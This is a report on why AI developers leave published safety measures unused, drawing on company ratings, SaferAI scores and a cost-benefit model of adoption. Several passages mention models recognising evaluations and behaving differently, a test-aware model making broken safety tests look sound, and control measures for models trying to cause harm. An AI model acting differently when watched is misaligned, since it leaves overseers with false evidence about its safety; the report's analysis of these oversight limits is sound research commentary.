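# Why AI developers leave known safety measures unused

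## Known safety measures and what counts as leaving one unused

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can help people write malware or plan a biological attack, and they sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend. Since about 2023, the companies that train these models have developed practices for finding and limiting such dangers, and have published many of them. A practice that is routine at one company may still be absent at a rival. Possible explanations include disbelief in the danger, doubt about the measures, cost, competition, ideology, poor organisation and a shortage of skilled staff, and a remedy for one of these may not address another.

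Testing a model's hacking ability is a clear example of a known safety measure. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can help an attacker, so several companies measure this skill before release. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares nine developers and records what each had made public up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 35 hacking puzzles, 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing a software flaw, and a set of crashes in the Firefox browser. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had also tested the model in a simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI had published a similar set of tests for GPT-5.5, with results from three outside testers. The index lists such tests as "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral's Mistral Large 3.

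The Chinese developer Z.ai is an intermediate case. It ran its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, the same 1,507-task test that Anthropic used, and published a score of 43.2%. But it presented the score as a measure of skill, and the Future of Life Institute did not accept it as risk assessment. A company can evidently run the test without adopting the safety measure, which consists of looking for danger and letting the result affect what the company does next.

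### The definition

In this report, a known safety measure is a practice that has been described publicly, has some evidence of benefit, and is already used by at least one developer or a comparable industry. Non-adoption means that a developer has not put such a measure into effect, whether it never adopted the measure, adopted it only on paper, delayed it or withdrew it. The term implies no blame, since a developer may have a good reason, and most of the argument is about which reasons are good.

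### The main measures

Developers can apply some safety measures before they train a model. For example, they can filter hazardous material, such as weapons-relevant biology or images of child abuse, out of the training data.

Once a model exists, dangerous-capability tests measure whether it could help with serious harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Developers can run them before adding safeguards, to see the worst the model could do, and again afterwards, to see whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one of the two. Its examples are now old models. Google's report on one of them, Gemini 1.5, covered only the model with safeguards in place, so readers could not tell how dangerous it would be if someone got round them. Another measure, outside testing before release,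 gives independent experts access to the model while the company can still change its plans.

Input and output filters are separate programs that read what a user types and what the model writes, and block dangerous exchanges. Model weight security protects the file of trained parameters, because a thief who copies it can run the model without the company's filters.

Other measures concern the organisation more than the software. Incident reporting means telling governments, other companies or the public when something goes seriously wrong. Whistleblower channels let employees raise safety concerns inside or outside the company, with protection against retaliation.

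A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a stated danger level. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve described safeguards for released models and eleven described security for model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds, the danger levels that trigger further precautions. Eight named conditions under which they would halt development. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes alongside a model to report its safety tests and known risks.

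### Three hard cases

Some safety methods exist only in research papers. For example, tamper-resistant unlearning aims to delete dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments, still lists this as a research problem, so a developer that does without it has not left a known measure unused.

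A research method can become a known safety measure. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained from a written set of rules about what to block, began as a research result and now protect working products. They count as known, but they are not necessarily easy to install. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) complains in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that more than a year after the paper appeared, there was still no software library for the method. Each company has to build its own version, and a smaller company's safety team may be only a handful of people. A measure is therefore "known" if a developer could find out what to do, however much work it would take.

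Filters work only while the model stays on the developer's own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, can run it without a filter. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, treats the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that developer-controlled safeguards have limited reach. It would be odd to fault a developer for omitting a filter that every user could delete, but the developer still bears some responsibility because it chose to publish the weights. The workable rule is to judge a measure by how the model reaches its users, and to consider the decision to publish weights separately, since it has its own reasons.

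Open-weight developers still have safety measures they can use under that rule. Bengio and colleagues describe careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. They also want developers to test, before release, what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. A company such as DeepSeek, which publishes its weights and also runs a chat service on its own servers, can filter that service as Anthropic filters Claude.

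The benefit of some measures is disputed, and these now include dangerous-capability tests. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside testing group, which found that the model often expressed awareness of being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matched what its developers intended.

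A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed the network was real, but a model that fails may be incapable or may be holding back. The tests are therefore still partly useful, which is enough to meet a definition that requires only some evidence of benefit. The definition deliberately requires little evidence because developers' doubt is one of the explanations that need examining. If a measure stopped being "known" whenever a developer doubted it, doubt could never explain why a developer left a known measure unused.

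### Four forms of non-adoption

The clearest case of leaving a safety measure unused is never adopting it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, more than two years after the first company published one.

Measures adopted only on paper are harder to spot. Elon Musk's company xAI has a framework with numerical thresholds, but the institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges it did not do so. The allegation has legal weight because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the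 frameworks they publish, so a measure adopted only on paper may also be unlawful there.

Delay matters most for measures meant to inform a decision. A test result that arrives after launch can still warn users, but it can no longer stop the launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures from a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covers 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the model for 31 releases, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The count starts two years before any company had a safety framework, which probably lowers the share, but nine in 857 is still very few.

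A developer that leaves a measure unused by withdrawing it cannot plead ignorance, because it once had the measure in place. The leading example is the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if one of them reaches a stated danger level before adequate safeguards exist. In December 2025, METR counted eight companies whose frameworks included conditions for halting development, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute found that by the following summer these four had weakened or cancelled their pledges to pause on their own, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the review panel, told the institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His statement is harsher than the finding, which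 concerns the wording of promises. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), read the finding as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had anything durable to replace it.

Outsiders can tell that a measure is unused much more confidently for some measures than for others. A system card or safety framework is meant to be read, so if nobody can find one, the developer has not adopted it in any useful sense. Tests, filters and weight security can exist in private. SemiAnalysis allowed that the Chinese companies might have run tests without publishing them, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The institute did not try to grade how well companies guard their weights, because they so rarely disclose it. "Not Mentioned" beside DeepSeek's name shows that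 DeepSeek did not report hacking tests, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek ran none.

### The claim that much is left undone

Leaving a safety measure unused matters more if the measure would do a lot of good, and several people who work on AI safety think the unused ones would. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al.) says that many recent AI incidents were "preventable with existing methods", and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. This claim carries some weight because it appears in a research agenda, where researchers have good reason to stress what they do not yet know. However, it is a collective judgement and does not specify how many incidents were preventable.

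On child safety, Bengio and colleagues write that the science is comparatively mature and that progress is limited by a lack of standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. For tools that detect abusive images or mark AI-made content, they name standardisation and adoption as the main barrier. More than willingness is missing, however, because safeguards that survive tampering are still partly a research problem, and abusive images come from open models as well as from commercial services that lack effective protection. The emphasis on adoption also does not apply to every other risk. For loss of control, their first priority is a kind of test that still works when the model can detect that it is being tested. Nobody has built such a test yet, so developers cannot adopt it.

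Segerie, who runs a French think tank called CeSIA, makes the broadest version of the claim. He argues that companies' failure to apply known good practices now limits AI safety more than a shortage of ideas does. In a rating he cites, the best company scored 35%, while a company that combined the best practices found across the industry would have scored 59%. He adds that most companies still don't report incidents, and that Anthropic has more than once accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning. Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading that reasoning, and training a model to make it look good can destroy its value as evidence. Segerie acknowledges that he has an interest in the matter, since his organisation does the sort of advocacy he wants more of.

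The most quoted line in his post comes from Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris says that five years ago he thought it would take a deep new insight to resolve the danger of AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Now it looks to him more like "a list of 40 things", none of which seems that hard, and doing them would probably remove much of the problem. But he has also sharply lowered his estimate of how many of them AI companies have the time or willingness to do. This is an expert's impression, and he does not name the forty things here, so readers cannot check how many meet the definition of a known measure, or how many seem easy only to someone who does not have to ship a product.

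One commenter on the post was unconvinced that current best practice is sufficient, or even that a modest set of measures would bring most of the benefit. The rating gives this doubt some support, since a company with every best practice in the industry would still score 41 points below the maximum. Segerie replied that his claim concerned the risk from present and near-term models. Whether any known method would suffice for superhuman systems is a separate question, and he grants that nobody knows how to align one reliably. His main answer was that developers would find out whether the measures are sufficient by using them. Tests, incident reports and disclosure reduce risk directly, and they also produce evidence about whether the other measures are working, which a developer that skips them would lack.

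This is a good reply for measures that yield information. It is weaker for measures like weight security, where a company may learn of a failure only after the theft, if at all. Another commenter challenged Segerie about models that keep learning after release. He accepted that these would probably break a good part of today's tests, but answered that noticing when a method stops working is part of managing risk. However, a model that recognises a test can make a broken method appear to work, leaving the developer with a reassuring result and no easy way to tell that it is worthless.

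## What outside ratings of developers measure and show

Much of the evidence about unused safety measures comes from outside organisations that rate AI companies. The broadest rating is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which are practices or results such as whether independent experts could test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities).

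The institute's staff gathered evidence from system cards, research papers, news reports and outside safety tests. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, with nearly half the questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned it, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Six are academics who work on machine learning or AI governance, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

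Each expert graded only the domains they knew well, against a fixed standard, so every company could earn an A. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer who cared most about outside testing could base most of the risk assessment grade on it. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domains to get an overall score. Each domain counts for a sixth of that score, whether it has ten indicators, like information sharing, or four, like existential safety. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers cannot tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought a company mediocre or that the reviewers disagreed.

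### The grades and how they moved

Scores follow the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The winter figures below come from the edition the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Both times |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Both times |
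| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Summer only |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | Neither time |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | Winter only |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | No |

The text and tables of the summer edition differ on two grades. OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in the text but a C in the table. The C fits the institute's arithmetic, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute evidently rounds down, since Anthropic's 2.66 would otherwise be a B-. For existential safety, the institute writes in its summary that no company exceeded a C-, but the highest grade in the table is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share. The D+ is probably right, since it also appears in the detailed findings.

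Grades vary most for governance and accountability, from a B for Anthropic to an F for Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Grades for current harms and for safety frameworks both run from B- to F, and four of the nine companies had no safety framework. Grades vary least for existential safety, because every company did badly. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy, but scored them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers.

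Grades that vary widely between companies are the better sign that known measures are going unused, since they mean that some company has done what others have not. If every grade is low, the measures may not exist yet, or every company may have dropped a known one. An example of a dropped measure is the human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. In winter the institute listed the lack of such a trial in Anthropic's latest round of tests as a deterioration. By summer no company had run one on the flagship model under review. A comparison between companies would no longer single out any of them for this, although the method is as well known as before.

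Meta was the only company whose overall score rose, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI, but it already ranked lower and had fewer places to lose. Some of this movement may come from the survey, which Meta skipped in winter and xAI skipped in summer. Returning the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers also supply evidence for other domains. In information sharing, Meta rose from D- to D+, while xAI dropped from C to D.

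Whether companies answered the survey does not explain every change in the scores. Z.ai answered both times and its score still fell, and Meta's grade for its safety framework rose after it published a more detailed one. Between editions, two reviewers also left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. Differences of a few hundredths of a point therefore mean very little, even when they lower a company's letter grade, as they did OpenAI's. xAI's fall of about half a point is harder to dismiss because its grades dropped in four of the six domains.

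Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and pointed out that more than half of them had taken part. The number taking part had stayed at five, though, out of eight companies in winter and nine in summer.

### SaferAI's ratings and the gap at the leading company

SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, rates companies on their safety frameworks alone. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which used 65 criteria. A company scored 0% on a criterion that its framework did not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. The Future of Life Institute summed up the result in its newsletter as weak to very weak risk management at all twelve companies. These scores are now out of date. SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, and by then Anthropic had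 replaced the policy scored in 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of SaferAI's rating method, but SaferAI's own staff wrote this academic study, so it is not an independent check on the ratings. The researchers adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. One researcher gave initial scores for the first three headings and another scored governance, then two more checked every score for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses,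 scored lowest with 8%.

SaferAI also calculates what a company would score if it matched the industry's best commitment on every criterion. It takes the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combines these using the usual weights. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria. Company A scores 75% and 10%, an average of 42.5%, and company B scores 25% and 50%, an average of 37.5%. A could raise its average by 20 points, to 62.5%, by matching B on the second criterion.

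In the version that Segerie cites, the combined company would score 24 points more than the leader. This gap reflects measures that were known but that even the leader did not use. The combined company would still fall 41 points short of the maximum because no company had committed to the remaining measures. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes a lower figure for the combined company from SaferAI's own website, and the academic study gives another.

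| Version of the figures | Leader | Combined company | Unused at the leader | Missing everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segerie's post | 35% | 59% | 24 points | 41 points |
| SaferAI's site, quoted by beSpacific | 35% | 53% | 18 points | 47 points |
| Stelling and colleagues | 34% | 54% | 20 points | 46 points |

The argument holds whichever version is used. Even the highest-scoring company could have gained roughly 20 points by copying its peers, and a company at the median could have tripled its score. But the scores measure what companies wrote, weighted by what SaferAI considers important, and nobody has shown that a 20-point gain would reduce the danger by any particular amount. Stelling and colleagues say only that closing the gap could bring a substantial improvement if better frameworks are associated with lower risk.

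The last column of the table also contains some known measures, because a practice that a comparable industry already uses counts as known. For example, every AI company scored below 25% on stating the maximum risk it is prepared to accept, which is an established part of risk management in other industries. The gap at the leader therefore probably understates how much was known and unused. Other missing points reflect a lack of knowledge. On the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, since few proven safeguards exist.

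The gap between typical and best practice was largest in governance. A company that combined the best commitments of all its peers would have scored 75% on governance, while the median score was 20%. For risk analysis, the scores were 39% and 17%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. That seems right, and it means that the largest group of unused measures is made up of fairly ordinary corporate arrangements that companies can adopt without a scientific advance.

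### Ratings of disclosure and behaviour

A company can disclose a lot about a model without making it safer, so it is useful to rate disclosure separately. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release.

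The average scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable, although the *AI Index Report* interprets the fall as a sign that companies became less transparent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators more demanding. They also added four companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image generator Midjourney. A company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points, and low-scoring newcomers could have pulled down the average. The 2025 scores are better evidence that disclosure was poor than that it had worsened.

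Testers can also rate models on their behaviour rather than on their developers' documents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that a new tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Open-weight models did worst. A company cannot improve a result like this by writing a better policy, which is an advantage over the other ratings. However, testers cannot tell from bad behaviour alone which safety measure was missing. An open-weight model might behave badly because its developer did too little safety training, or because the testers ran it without the filters that a company would add to its own service.

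### Where the ratings can mislead

The Future of Life Institute often cannot tell whether a company's silence reflects poor practice. It also cannot check what companies do report, and assumes that they tell the truth. Its Index covers how companies assess the hacking risks of their models but not how they secure their model weights, so a company with careless weight security could rank first. Stelling and colleagues point out that their own method can underrate a company that does good work but writes little about it, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework included a commitment to share test results.

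Reviewers can also reward a document while disapproving of the company's conduct. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which reviewers criticised it for retreating from its pause commitment, apparently because the framework was still the most detailed in the industry. Z.ai and Alibaba had no framework to grade but still got a D- in that domain, partly for signing general commitments. The institute itself concluded that executives' statements about safety are an unreliable guide to what their companies do. The panel does try to account for misconduct that has become public. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. Such corrections depend on journalists, courts or employees exposing the conduct, so they probably affect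 companies that attract a lot of attention the most.

The choice of indicators reflects what the rater cares about. The institute gives existential safety a sixth of the total, although it acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover planning for it. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A rater who thought such a ban unwise would probably not count the endorsement as good practice.

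The domain grades give a rough test of how much these priorities matter. In every domain, Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. Reweighting the six domains could change the order of these four only by putting OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, because OpenAI narrowly leads on risk assessment, though both have a C+ there. The order is less certain lower down. Z.ai and Alibaba both beat Meta on current harms, and only a hundredth of a point separates them overall.

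This test cannot detect bias in the indicators, which is what Mistral alleges. The company told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that download them decide which safety controls to add. This objection is fair for one indicator, which covers whether a developer prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by further training. But Mistral also received an F for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and a company can test its models, publish a framework and protect whistleblowers whether or not it releases its weights.

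The ranking of even large companies can depend on what is being rated. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because they scored only the companies' frameworks, and Google DeepMind's contained more optional wording. The Future of Life Institute also considered Google DeepMind's tests, research and system cards, and puts it well ahead. Both results can be correct, but neither supports an unqualified claim that one company is safer than the other.

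The raters are not wholly independent of the companies or of one another. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and then placed it third of twelve, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own safety frameworks domain, although its reviewers set the grades. Agreement between the two ratings about a framework is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters would be.

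These problems affect the ranking more than they affect the list of omissions. DeepSeek has no published safety framework and Mistral has no whistleblowing policy, however the ratings are weighted. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to argue that the measure is impractical. This somewhat narrows the possible explanations for the omissions, although a measure that is practical for Anthropic may still be too expensive for a much smaller company.

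The ratings do not show which of the remaining explanations is correct. Z.ai, xAI and Mistral all received an F for governance, but the institute's comments on them differ. It found that Mistral's leaders tend to play down the risks of advanced AI, that xAI showed no sign of having a meaningful safety team, and that Z.ai left the most serious dangers to government guidance. A company that doubts the danger needs a different remedy from one that lacks the staff to deal with it, but both can receive the same grade. Explaining why a company left a safety measure unused requires evidence about how it made that decision.

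## How a developer decides whether to adopt a measure

Outsiders rarely see how a developer decides on a safety measure, but they can list what the decision might depend on. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It describes a developer that weighs expected gains against costs in money, and adopts a measure if

q × L × e + E > c + r + v

| Term | Meaning | Possible cause of non-adoption |
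|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that the developer gives to the harm | Disbelief in the risk, if q is low |
| L | Loss that the developer itself would bear | Harm falls mainly on others, if L is low |
| e | Share of the risk that the developer thinks the measure removes | Doubt that the measure works, if e is low |
| E | Outside penalty that the developer avoids by adopting | Weak rules or public pressure, if E is low |
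| c | Direct cost, including delay, which would exist even without rivals | Cost and delay, if c is high |
| r | Competitive loss, which arises only because rivals do without the measure | Competition, if r is high |
| v | Value that the developer places on not restricting the model | Ideology, if v is high |

Multiplying q, L and e gives the loss that the developer expects the measure to prevent. All the terms are the developer's own estimates, which may be wrong. A developer that decides to adopt the measure may still fail to do so if it lacks the necessary staff, skill, computing power or internal authority, or if the decision doesn't reach the right people.

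### A worked example

Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $10 billion, and thinks a filter would halve the risk. The filter would prevent an expected loss of $50 million (1% × $10 billion × 50%). It would cost $20 million to build and run, and another $40 million in business lost to rivals that have no filter (r). The developer faces no penalty and has no objection in principle, so E and v are zero. It declines the filter because the total cost of $60 million is more than the $50 million saved. If a law made its rivals install the same filter, r would fall to zero and the developer would adopt it.

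| Case | Expected loss prevented | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals have no filter | $50m | $60m | Declines |
| Law binds rivals | $50m | $20m | Adopts |
| Law binds rivals, but q = 0.1% | $5m | $20m | Declines |
| Law binds rivals, but e = 10% | $10m | $20m | Declines |
| Law binds rivals, but v = $40m | $50m | $60m | Declines |

In the last three cases, the developer declines for reasons unrelated to competition. Someone who saw only the refusal could not tell whether the developer feared its rivals, doubted the danger, doubted the filter or disliked restrictions.

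Causes can also combine so that removing only one of them changes nothing. If q is 0.1% and the rivals have no filter, the developer sees a benefit of $5 million and a cost of $60 million. Convincing it that the risk is really 1% raises the benefit to $50 million, which is still less than the cost. If the rivals are instead required to use the filter too, the cost falls to $20 million, but the benefit remains $5 million. The developer adopts the filter only if both its disbelief and the competition are addressed, since the benefit is then $50 million and the cost $20 million.

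Some safety work can give a developer a competitive advantage because it attracts customers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives the example of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Customers notice them, so a company that solved the problem would gain an advantage. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that preventing rare catastrophes does not reliably bring such an advantage.

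### Harm that falls on other people

L covers only the developer's own losses. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $3 billion in compensation and lost business. With q at 1% and e at 50%, the filter would prevent an expected $500 million of damage, 25 times its direct cost of $20 million. But only $15 million of that would be the developer's own loss, so the developer declines to use the filter. It would do so even if it had estimated every probability correctly and had no rivals.

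According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of sexual images that people make with AI without the subject's consent, which harm the victims psychologically and socially. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar problem in software security, where the developer loses nothing from a flaw until someone exploits it, and even then the losses often fall on other people.

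*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, includes a comment from an anonymous expert who takes the argument to its extreme. The expert writes that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the economy, but that nobody could make them pay for other people's deaths if it caused human extinction. L would not be zero, because the developer's own staff would die too, but it would still leave out everyone else's deaths. The comment is not a finding of the survey.

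A developer bears some of the harm through the prices it can charge. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The supplier chooses how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each business over a fee. The businesses can add their own safety training, and only they lose money when the chatbot makes a mistake.

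The supplier still gains from safety in this model, because businesses will pay more for a safer product. But the businesses keep part of the benefit when they bargain over the fee, so the supplier may spend less on safety than would be best for the market as a whole. Competition between the businesses, however, generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's analysis covers routine errors and excludes catastrophes. The incentives it describes also give little protection to bystanders, who are not customers and have no fee to bargain over.

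Bankruptcy limits L as well, since a company cannot pay out more than it has. Trout examined which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but that startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt and leave victims only partly compensated. He thought the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors provided more money. He used figures from mid-2025, and the startups' finances have changed a lot since then. Trout concluded that other problems, including competition and overconfidence, matter at least as much as limited assets, which he had previously presented as the industry's main distortion.

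The difference between L and the total harm can even make a safety measure harmful. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but too dangerous for the release to benefit society. Suppose a release would earn the developer $80 million, while an accident would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. Without the filter, the risk of an accident is 1%, which gives the developer an expected loss of $100 million, so it doesn't release the model. The filter costs $20 million and halves the expected loss to $50 million, for a total of $70 million, so the developer releases the model. Everyone else then faces an expected loss of $450 million, which they would have avoided without the filter. The inequality does not cover this case because it assumes that the developer will release the model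 with or without the filter.

### The trade-off between safety and usefulness

Buck Shlegeris often uses a simpler model, which he explains in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, a developer has a safety budget, the amount of usefulness, money or time it will give up for safety. Within that budget, it adopts the measures that reduce risk most relative to what it gives up.

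Suppose a developer will accept a 3% slowdown in its work. Monitoring its models would remove 30% of the risk and slow the work by 2%, while stricter access controls would remove another 20% and slow it by 4%. The developer adopts only the monitoring. Someone who wants the developer to adopt both measures could invent access controls that slow the work by only 1%, or persuade the developer to accept a 6% slowdown. Shlegeris calls the first approach improving safety technology and the second increasing the safety budget.

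Better techniques raise e or lower c in the inequality. The safety budget combines nearly all the other terms, so one cannot tell from its size whether the developer doubts the danger, fears its rivals or expects other people to bear the harm.

Shlegeris distinguishes two situations in which a developer might do less than a safety advocate wants. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the advocate's beliefs and values but is under pressure. For instance, it may think it would be disastrous if a rival a year behind caught up. Under "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the danger, but people who do care have some influence over it, for example as valued employees who could threaten to quit. In the simplest version, the company agrees to make changes up to a certain total burden, and the employees can choose the ones that reduce risk most. If the company shares their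 values and disagrees only about the probability of harm, good evidence may also persuade it to accept a larger burden.

He recommends both better techniques and a larger budget in these situations, but a larger budget is a doubtful aim for the rushed reasonable developer. If the developer shares the advocate's values, it already weighs the danger of its own model against the danger of falling behind as the advocate would. Pressure to spend more could upset that balance. Cheaper techniques or a slower race would help without this drawback.

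The trade-off model fails when a developer adopts measures to satisfy someone else, and Shlegeris thinks such cases may be the more important ones. A company worried about angry employees will look for the cheapest way to calm them, even if their opinions are poorly informed. If the pressure comes from outside assessors, the company will concentrate on what the assessors can justify to their own audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, favour ones they can verify, and deal with lobbying.

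A law that only capped the total risk would leave companies free to find the most efficient measures, but Shlegeris considers such a law unrealistic. He expects companies to run roughly a 10% or 20% chance of an AI takeover each year, which he thinks regulators would never knowingly allow. He would almost certainly distrust a company's assessment that put the risk below the legal limit.

The inequality can represent this problem because E does not depend on e. If a measure removed no risk but omitting it would bring a $70 million penalty, a developer would adopt it at a cost of $60 million, although nobody would be safer. A developer that wants a better rating might also write a more detailed safety framework and change nothing else. For this reason, Shlegeris favours measures that would still work if a half-hearted company installed them. His example is AI control, a set of methods for preventing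 a model from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. He thinks outsiders can check these methods more reliably than they can check a model's intentions.

### Capability, opportunity and motivation

Health researchers face a similar problem when doctors don't follow well-supported guidelines. In *The behaviour change wheel*, Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) reviewed 19 frameworks for changing behaviour and built a new one around three conditions. Capability is the knowledge and skill to do something. Opportunity covers everything outside a person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. Motivation includes habits and emotions as well as deliberate choices.

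The inequality mostly describes deliberate motivation. Rivals and laws are part of a developer's opportunity, and they affect the inequality by changing what the developer wants to do. Capacity roughly matches capability, except that Michie and colleagues also count knowledge as capability, so a developer that had never heard of a measure would lack capability. Their framework also includes habit, which the inequality omits. A team that has always tested its models after launch may keep doing so without comparing the benefits and drawbacks.

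Michie and colleagues give the example of doctors who do not advise patients to stop smoking. A study found that only one factor, fear of harming the relationship with the patient, explained much of the difference between doctors. Michie and colleagues argue that this factor should not be the only target, because the doctors also lacked time and got little reward for giving advice. If every doctor is short of time, a comparison between doctors will not reveal the shortage as a cause. For the same reason, a comparison between AI developers may miss pressures that affect them all, such as competition.

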